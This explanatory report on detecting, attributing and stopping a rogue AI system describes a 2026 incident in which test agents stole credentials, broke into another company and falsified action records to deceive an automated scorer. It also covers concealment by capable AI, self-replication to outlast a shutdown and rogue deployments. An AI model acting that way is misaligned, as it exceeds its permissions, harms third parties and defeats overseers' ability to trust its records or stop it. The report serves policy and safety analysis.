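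The medians are biased because they exclude intrusions that nobody discovered. They come from incidents that Mandiant investigated, over more than 500,000 hours of work. Criminals who lock a company's files and demand money lower the median because they soon reveal themselves, so a lower median doesn't necessarily mean that defenders have become better at finding intruders. Mandiant (2026) links the recent rise to attackers who hide in equipment that security tools don't usually monitor.

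An intrusion that goes unnoticed for a long time is also harder to trace. Many companies keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so an investigator who discovers a 400-day-old intrusion may find that the company deleted the records of how it began before anyone noticed it.

Companies also depend heavily on outsiders to tell them about intrusions. In 2025, the first evidence came from outside the victim company in 48 per cent of cases, down from 57 per cent in 2024. OpenAI had outside evidence from 16 July, when Hugging Face published its disclosure, but took four more days to recognise that the disclosure described its own agents.

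### When nobody knows who is attacking

Schneier thinks the July intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model behind it had come from a Chinese company. RAND, an American research organisation, had already explored a similar but much more violent scenario in its *Robot Insurgency* exercise, where participants had to advise the US president during a cyberattack before they knew who was behind it.

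*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them senior, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who consider such crises.

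Each run lasted about two hours and had two rounds. The first was set just after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with reports of similar attacks around the world. Participants had to decide how to respond, how to deal with uncertainty about who the attacker was, and how to prevent further attacks. The second round was set a week later, when investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. Participants then had to reconsider their advice.

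Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they thought the United States would very quickly need China's help to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

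A government can't easily prepare for a confrontation with China while asking it for close cooperation. Acting on a wrong guess could therefore do more harm than waiting, because it might alienate the country whose help was most urgently needed. But participants worried about further attacks while they waited, and Smith and colleagues report that this uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive measures.

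Participants suggested several measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Responders can begin these steps before they finish tracing the attack, which speeds up the response. Participants were less sure about shutting down specific systems, because they didn't know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown.

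The exercise can't show how long attribution would take, because its designers set the time at one week. A two-hour discussion in which two-thirds of the participants were analysts also can't show what officials would do under real pressure. The exercise does show that the need for attribution can delay the decision even when everyone agrees that something must be done. This problem hardly arose at Hugging Face, which removed the intruder without knowing who was behind it, but a government considering military action would have to care who was responsible.

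### Warning signs that outsiders could watch for

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes monitoring loss of control in the way that intelligence agencies watch for an impending attack. They draw up a list of signs in advance and then check whether any of them have appeared. The institute lists seven for AI:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals while appearing to cooperate;
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones;
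- deceiving people;
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement;
- acquiring resources or access without permission;
- pursuing a goal that fitted the training but causes harm in a new situation;
- gradually drifting away from the intended behaviour.

The institute then assigns a warning level from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several such systems. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have fundamentally failed and few ways remain to contain the damage.

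The July intrusion is hard to place on this scale because the scale separates tests from real use, and this test reached another company's systems. It began in a controlled test, which points to level 1, but the agents took credentials, tried to deceive the scorer and did measurable harm to the other company, which fits much of level 4. The levels also describe how much evidence has accumulated about AI systems in general, so a responder on 27 June could not have used them alone to decide whether to stop a particular run.

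Most of the seven signs are also hard to see from outside. Usually only the developer can read a model's reasoning or compare its behaviour over time. Unauthorised acquisition of resources is the main exception, because the resources often belong to someone else. On 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, agents misused accounts on Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face could in principle have noticed, but a few new files from a handful of accounts would hardly have stood out on a platform of that size.

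Even when an outsider notices something, its meaning may be unclear. *Signals in the Noise* lists possible explanations ranging from unintended goals to publicity stunts, so one suspicious event would rarely be enough to show what happened. Outside signs are therefore more useful when combined with information from the developer. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence, and they solved the case on the day they compared it.

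### Whether a capable AI would stay hidden

All these detection times come from intruders that somebody eventually caught. A more capable AI system might avoid doing anything suspicious until it was ready to act. If so, people could learn little from less capable systems about how much warning they would get.

Concealment could also let such a system complete the slow steps that can make a plan too long for a month while it still appeared harmless. It would then need the month only for the remaining steps. If it had permission for everything it did to prepare, the head start would not yet have begun. If its preparations included unauthorised access, the head start would have begun without anyone knowing, and could last much longer than a month.

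The espionage figures show that patient human intruders can stay hidden for months. The agents of July 2026, by contrast, overloaded a service until it failed, sent tens of thousands of messages and wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. But Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agents they studied had falsified parts of the record of their actions. All the falsifications they found were small experiments, and in the reasoning they examined, the purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer, never people. They could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsifications.

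This is good evidence that those agents had no plan to hide from OpenAI's staff. It is much weaker evidence about AI systems in general, because nobody would have written a report about a system that hid successfully. Cotra's personal view, published in Planned Obsolescence, is that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. The techniques the agents developed to fool a scorer could also mislead a human investigator who relied on the same records.

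There are nevertheless limits to how well a large group of agents can hide. Suppose that each of n copies has a probability p of giving itself away during a month, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay hidden is

P(hidden) = (1 − p)^n

If each copy has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being discovered during the month, ten copies have a 95 per cent chance of all staying hidden. For 1,200 copies, the number on the message board, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. Using more copies to work faster therefore makes a system easier to discover.

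The formula assumes that copies act independently, which is doubtful because copies of the same model tend to behave alike, and if one is careful the others may be too. However, agents running on the same model disagreed in July about whether to take part, so copies do not always behave alike. The formula also counts a copy as discovered as soon as it gives itself away. At OpenAI, agents gave themselves away in May and June, but the tests continued until 19 July.

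Waiting is also risky for the AI system. Developers often replace and retrain their models, so a system that waits for the perfect moment may lose its access or its goals first. This gives it some reason to act before its preparations are complete, when people are more likely to notice it.

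## How quickly governments and courts can order an AI system stopped

Within hours, governments and courts can order a known company to shut off an AI system, but they may need years if they first have to find a culprit abroad or pass a new law. The table gives a dated example of each main kind of response.

| Kind of response | Example | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order to a known company | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Written order to loss of access | Under 5 hours |
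| Emergency court order | Waledac, a network of hijacked computers, February 2010 | Complaint to order | Same day |
| Emergency order by a regulator | US rail safety order, August 2013 | Accident to order | 27 days |
| Criminal investigation across borders | Avalanche, a criminal server network, 2012 to 2016 | Start of investigation to shutdown | Over 4 years |
| New statute | New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Signature to entry into force | 378 days |

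Only the rail figure counts from the harm, while the others count from when somebody wrote the order, filed the complaint, opened the investigation or signed the bill. Defenders who took 14 days to detect an intrusion, the median in Mandiant's 2025 cases, could still get a same-day court order well within the month. An order from a regulator that took another 27 days would arrive on day 41.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

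The US government intervened three days after Fable 5 became public. Anthropic had released it on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on the evening of 11 June that it had found a way around the safeguards. At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access by about 10 pm, roughly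 a day after Amazon's call.

Accounts of that Friday's earlier events differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Both may be true, though the official's account implies that Anthropic had been refusing for hours before the call. The models stayed online for more than seven hours after the 90 minutes ran out, and Anthropic acted only on the written order.

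That order worked quickly mainly because it went to one known company, Anthropic, which could cut off all its users centrally and obeyed even though it considered the order wrong. The Commerce Department also relied on existing export controls, so it did not wait for a judge or a new law. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

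An AI system running on stolen computers would have no managers to receive such a letter. The directive also covered only who could use the models. Nobody claimed that Fable 5 was acting by itself or resisting a shutdown, so the case is weak evidence of how fast a government could stop a system that was doing either.

### The risk of stopping the wrong system

The government acted before showing much evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses, and Anthropic found that other public models could discover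 them too.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read Amazon's findings and told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to them. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further government punishment of Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Others thought the company had invited the order by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law halts dangerous machines, adds that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Because the government disclosed so little, outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was justified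 or political.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the technique. This suggests the flaw was worth fixing, but doesn't establish whether it justified cutting off a product with hundreds of millions of users.

How much evidence a government should have before it acts depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the system will do serious harm if it keeps running, H the size of that harm and C the cost of the stop. If a stop would prevent all the harm, it is worth its cost when

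p × H > C

Suppose a suspension costs $1 billion. To justify it, the chance of harm has to exceed 1 per cent if the possible harm is $100 billion, or 50 per cent if it is $2 billion. Acting on thin evidence is therefore easier to defend when the possible damage is very large or cannot be undone. This calculation doesn't settle a case like Fable 5, because the parties disagreed about how likely the harm was.

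It also leaves out how one stop affects the next. A company that expects abrupt orders might share less about its models' weaknesses, or it might obey faster, as one person who spoke to Axios expected.

A wrongful stop can also do damage that outlasts it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

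Officials can limit the harm by stopping a system first and reviewing the decision soon afterwards. US environmental regulators can issue some emergency orders themselves, but these last at most 60 days. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, and asked for a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

### Emergency court orders

A court can act as fast as the Commerce Department did. On 22 February 2010, Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia for an order against Waledac, a botnet (a network of computers that criminals control through malicious software). The court granted the order the same day, cutting off 277 internet domains that the criminals used to run the network. In April 2011, the US government obtained a similar order from a court in Connecticut against another botnet, Coreflood.

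Neither Microsoft nor the government knew who the criminals were, so Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants and the government sued 13. Investigators had to show the court which domains or servers to cut off, but they could identify the owners later. The same approach could save time with an AI system running on rented or stolen computers, because a judge could act against the computers before anyone had worked out whose system it was.

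Courts could issue the orders quickly because the applicants had already investigated the threats. Microsoft had investigated Waledac for months, and Coreflood had been operating for years. Perez points out that a quick ruling cannot make up for the time investigators need to detect a threat and find a place to intervene.

A court order issued without hearing the other side is temporary. Under US federal rules, it normally lasts at most 14 days, and a judge can extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent, for a total of 28 days. The applicant therefore has to prepare for a full hearing while the emergency may still be going on.

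Ordinary lawsuits take far longer, and they can delay a company's efforts to protect itself. The networking site LinkedIn blocked the company hiQ from automatically collecting data from its pages. A court ordered LinkedIn to lift the block while the case continued, and LinkedIn prevailed only in late 2022, more than five years after the dispute began. A company that blocks someone else's AI agent might face a similar dispute over its right to do so.

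### Orders from regulators

On 6 July 2013, a runaway train carrying crude oil derailed in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada's transport ministry ordered new precautions for parked trains 17 days later. The US Federal Railroad Administration issued its own emergency order on 2 August, 27 days after the accident, but railways did not have to obey it until 1 September, 57 days after the accident. The US order therefore meets a one-month test only if one counts to the day it was issued.

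The US regulator was writing a rule for every American railway in response to an accident in another country. The time its order took better indicates how quickly a government can issue industry-wide emergency rules than how quickly it can halt one operator.

Aviation regulators were much quicker with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day, Europe's regulator within two and the United States within three, all before investigators had established the cause. The first crash was on 29 October 2018, 135 days before the American order. A single crash could have had many causes, but two similar ones within five months suggested a fault in the aircraft. If an AI system's first harmful act looks like an ordinary malfunction, regulators may also wait for a second before ordering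 the system stopped.

California suspended the driverless-taxi company Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The regulator accused Cruise of not showing it the full video at first. When officials depend on a company for evidence, the company can delay their decision by supplying it late.

How fast a regulator can act also depends on its legal powers. A US workplace inspector who finds imminent danger at a plant cannot close it, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do so. Under the EU AI Act, a national authority that finds a dangerous system in breach of the rules must give the company no more than 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict or ban the system. Allowing the full 15 working days, or three weeks, would leave only nine days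 of a month for everything else.

### Investigations across borders

Avalanche was a network of servers that criminals rented to spread malicious software and steal bank passwords. German police began investigating it in 2012 and shut it down on 30 November 2016 with the help of investigators and prosecutors from 30 countries.

The investigators took four years because they wanted to identify the people behind the network and strike everywhere on the same day. Just interrupting such a network would take less time, but even a single step can take more than a month. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer another country's formal request for evidence. Police can ask colleagues abroad to preserve data much sooner, but preserving data helps with a later trial more than it helps stop an attack.

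Courts also disagree about how far their orders reach. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove certain search results worldwide. Two years later, the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a case about personal data. Stopping an AI system with copies in several countries might therefore take several orders, even if one judge acted at once.

Companies can sometimes avoid this delay by sharing evidence voluntarily, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July 2026.

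### When companies have to report an incident

Developers hold much of the evidence a government needs to act on an AI system, so California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents". California gives them 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

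The reporting deadlines matter less than the threshold for what must be reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all three laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four types of event. Three of the four require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. By the time such harm occurs, officials would probably have heard about it without a report.

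The July intrusion injured nobody, so only the fourth form could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider each condition.

- **Deception.** The agents broke out of their restrictions, but they may simply have been using every available means to solve the task.
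- **Outside a test of that behaviour.** OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. This condition is arguably met.
- **Higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and far from the mass casualties the laws have in mind.

They wrote before outside investigators found that some agents had falsified records to deceive the automated scorer. That finding strengthens the case for deception, though whether a scorer counts as one of the developer's controls is still debatable. It does little to meet the third condition.

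If the laws had covered such incidents and had treated OpenAI's alert of 27 June as the moment of discovery, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the day after the break-in.

Even an early report might not have led to a stop. According to Arnold and Llerena, existing laws require reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary, and some restrict what information states may share about models that companies use internally. Perez notes that neither the California nor the New York law gives officials the power to halt a model.

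The EU's threshold for reporting is broader. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. The July intrusion fits these categories better because a breach can qualify without injuring anyone. It is less clear how the code applies to a model that its developer has not released, such as the one behind most of the agents in the attack.

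Reporting to the authorities quickly also takes staff away from containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at first and a full report once the danger has passed.

### New laws

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Four months later, in late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January and wants the bill passed before then. After enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules.

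The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most expensive and profitable AI systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down. A federal department could order them to do so after an incident that killed at least 10 people or cost $100 million, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. It could also act without such harm, for example if a system sabotaged a shutdown command or hid its actions from its monitors. The company would carry out the order, and could face penalties of $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order.

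Like the state laws, the bill might not have covered the July breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

In September, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would make the companies themselves responsible for using the switch. A single objection blocks such a request, and Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected that as a further delay.

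The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its supporters still have to decide how far it should override state laws.

Prospects for federal legislation may improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts difficulty because lawmaking is slow and President Trump opposes anything that could hinder the industry. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts, who thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. The experts answered in early 2025, well before the July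 intrusion and before the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace, so their forecast may be out of date.

A law can also take effect long after it passes. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, the state replaced its text in March 2026, and the act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. No legislature is likely to write a law and bring it into force during a month-long attack. But an existing law can make the response much faster. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives online platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, and the victim doesn't need a court order.

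Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. Three of the seven, in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. Vietnam's authorities can demand a temporary suspension after a serious incident. In South Korea, any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in a real emergency. The EU requires a stop function in high-risk systems, but only the companies that use those systems can operate it.

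### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped at all. He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, which contained 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two AI models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Perez removed 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

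In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stop came from:

| Source of the stop | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or regulator | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting off the system | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

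Public authorities ordered 99 of the stops, or about 8 per cent of all the incidents. Companies and other private bodies acted more often. In the July intrusion, Hugging Face and OpenAI also acted without an order.

The classifications are uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 91 per cent of cases on whether AI was central to the harm (Cohen's kappa 0.47), in 80 per cent on what stopped the system (0.46) and in 60 per cent on whether a stop would have been feasible (0.32). Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. It tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. But when Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he reclassified five, so both models sometimes made the same mistake.

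The finding that 80 per cent of systems were never stopped also doesn't mean that responses were slow. One of the incidents is a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla driving on Autopilot. The harm was over in seconds, so no court or regulator could have interrupted it. Perez does not count withdrawing a product after the harm is complete as a stop.

To measure how quickly AI systems are stopped, researchers would need to know when the harm began, when somebody noticed, when somebody ordered a stop and when the stop took effect. Perez recorded what stopped each system, but not the intervals between these events. Individual cases give an idea of the range. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after it began producing racist messages. American courts went on using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, for years after critics had documented its errors.

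An average calculated from such a database would still be misleading. Like Mandiant's dwell times, it would leave out incidents that nobody detected, which would make responses look faster than they are. It would also leave out most cases where a quick stop prevented all harm, because these seldom make the news, and this omission would make responses look slower than they are.

Perez counted 632 incidents in which a stop was possible in principle but not available. In 506 of them, the means to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to make others use them. This is his most important result for AI agents, though the figure of 506 depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content mainly as a legal problem.

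The pattern was reversed for systems that acted with little supervision. Technical means were missing in 30 of 35 such incidents, and legal authority in only 5. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, so this is weak evidence about systems like OpenAI's. If the pattern holds for them, ordering them stopped sooner would achieve little, because nobody would yet have the means to carry out the order.

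## How long it takes to carry out a stop, and what preparation changes

Carrying out a decision to stop an AI system can take anywhere from minutes to years, depending mainly on where the system runs and how many owners have to act. A company can shut down a system that runs only on its own machines. If the system also uses accounts at other companies, each of those companies has to close its part. If copies run on machines in many countries, there may be nobody who can even list the machines.

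### A system on one company's machines

OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 provides measured times for the easiest kind of stop. The company owned the computers, employed the people who ran them and needed nobody's permission to switch the computers off.

| Step at OpenAI | Time after the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|
| Staff begin stopping the test runs | 5.5 hours |
| Staff block the test from running at all | 1 day |
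| Teams report all work with the experimental model family shut down | 4 days |
| OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 6 days |
| Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family | 10 days |

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff also removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July the company had locked away the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a stop may not last if the weights are still accessible.

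The version that staff found on 29 July was getting little use, so the ten days are a better measure of how long OpenAI took to find every version than of how long the agents remained dangerous. Still, the search took a third of a month at a company with full control of its own computers.

Any access a model has gained also remains after the model is stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems as well as stop the agents.

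Some companies now sell tools for stopping AI agents. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. The company says the order stays in effect even if the agent tries to evade it (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). That promise is easier to keep for credentials the customer issued than for stolen ones, which the agents of July 2026 used extensively.

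### A system with accounts at several companies

From 9 to 13 July, the agents also stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for part of the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI could not close these accounts by itself. Hugging Face had to revoke its own credentials, and the files at Organization 1 were on another company's computers. Modal reported that its platform had not been compromised, so the fault lay in the customer's application. The person best placed to act in such a case may be a customer who does not know anything is wrong.

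However, the models ran on OpenAI's computers, not on any of these outside accounts. Stopping them at OpenAI therefore ended the agents' activity everywhere, whereas Hugging Face's cut-off on 13 July protected only Hugging Face. When a system depends on one set of computers, finding those computers and stopping it there does more than closing any number of outside accounts. Stolen data and leaked credentials remain after the system is stopped, and their owners have to deal with them one by one.

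The problem is harder if the system rents computers from several companies and runs copies at each. The stop is then complete only when the slowest company has acted:

execution time = the longest of t1, t2, …, tn

Here t1 to tn are the times the n companies need. Suppose each of ten companies has a 90 per cent chance of cutting off its copies within two days, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is 35 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, the figure rises to 90 per cent. In practice the delays are not independent, because one company can warn the rest, and a holiday weekend can slow them all.

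### Copies in many countries

In 2024, METR described a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI systems spread beyond their developer's control and support themselves. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, to do this a system would have to earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when people tightened their security. Copies elsewhere would then keep running even if the developer switched off all its own servers.

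*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) finds that the threat models of METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in concept but all treat self-replication as a core danger. It also reports that AI systems copied themselves without human help and could use this ability to avoid a shutdown.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reported experiments in which models completed the whole process of breaking into a computer and copying themselves. Every model that succeeded was publicly available. Copying is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for some models. But success at copying is weak evidence that a model can earn an income, get enough hardware or survive a determined search.

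Estimates of how close AI systems are to managing all of it have changed quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* put the threshold at tasks that take a person weeks, while GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, was 11.3 hours. If "weeks" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach the threshold around May 2027. The estimate that counts cheating as success is already well past 80 hours. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems, so even a very long time horizon would not show that a system could earn money or hide from people looking for it.

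A system could also avoid the need for an income by using its developer's computers. METR examined this possibility in a May 2026 report on whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that a system might do this because developers train models to pursue solutions aggressively, and more computing power helps with many problems. Such a deployment might be hard to notice among a company's legitimate work, but once somebody noticed it, stopping it would resemble the first case, because one company could switch off the machines.

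A system that escapes may also be easy to stop at first. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which it is already independent but still relies on a few identifiable computers or networks. If people miss this window, they may face many copies on cloud servers and personal devices, each fairly unsophisticated but together very hard to remove. Carrying out a stop therefore takes longer when the earlier steps have been slow, and a week's delay in deciding can add far more than a week to the response time.

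### What botnets left behind

Networks of infected computers give some idea of how long copies can survive. Conficker, a malicious program, began spreading in November 2008 and infected millions of computers. Early in 2009, Microsoft and other organisations formed a working group that largely cut the infected machines off from whoever controlled them. But only the owners could clean the machines, and many didn't. Microsoft still detected Conficker on about 1.7 million computers at the end of 2011, three years after it appeared.

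The Emotet malware came back even after a more thorough operation. Authorities in eight countries took over its servers in January 2021, and in April an update distributed by German police removed it from infected computers. By mid-November, less than ten months after the takeover, Emotet was spreading again with the help of another criminal network.

Conficker stayed on the machines it had infected after its controllers lost contact with them. Emotet was removed from its machines, but people who could rebuild the network remained. A surviving copy of a capable AI agent might not need a controller and could do the rebuilding itself.

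How much time an incomplete stop gains depends on how fast the survivors multiply. If a fraction r of the copies survives and the number doubles every d days, the population returns to its old size after

time gained = d × log2(1/r)

| Share of copies removed | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10 days | 100 days |
| 99 per cent | 20 days | 199 days |
| 99.9 per cent | 30 days | 299 days |

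Removing 99.9 per cent of the fast system's copies delays it by only a month. Slowing its growth to the rate in the last column would gain far more time than raising the share removed to 99.99 per cent.

Hardware needs would probably slow a rogue AI system's spread. The Conficker worm could run on almost any office computer, but the most capable AI models may need specialised equipment and far more of it, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out. The system would therefore have fewer places to run. Companies that rent out computing power could check who was paying, and a larger operation would be easier to notice. People might be able to keep the operation small even if they could not find every copy.

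This advantage is smaller for less demanding models, which can spread more like ordinary malware. It also applies only to copies that are running, because storing a model takes much less equipment than running it. Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies could resume once people lifted emergency measures. He therefore separates containment from neutralisation, which means removing the threat before anyone restores the networks or computers.

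### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, assesses three measures against a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens the survival of the US government or humanity. Vermeer chose measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

The most targeted way to stop a rogue AI system is to release another AI program against it. The program could compete with the rogue system for computing power, or search for copies of it and delete them. Both ideas are speculative, and the program could itself get out of control. Gruetzemacher thinks a program that hunts a rogue AI would probably need as much freedom as its target. He would use it mainly to neutralise the rogue system after people had contained that system by other means, because the program could not immediately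 cut off the computers, networks and power the system depended on.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but each copy could keep running where it was. The internet also has no central switch. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, plus satellites and private lines. Physically disconnecting it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer thinks it could not be completely disconnected in time to help. Even a partial shutdown could disrupt banking, public safety and industrial controls. The people trying to remove the AI would also have to coordinate without the internet.

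The third measure is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Nobody can know in advance how much equipment the pulse would destroy. Buildings shield equipment, and large data centres may be among the better protected. Damage to electricity supplies could hurt people more than the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the conditions for using this option could all be met.

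He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a globally distributed rogue AI reliably. His assessment leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, because they lack global reach. He expects such measures to be better than a nuclear pulse where people can identify specific targets. An accurate list of the system's locations is therefore very valuable, because without one people have to choose between missing copies and disabling infrastructure that everyone depends on.

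### Plans, drills and severity classes

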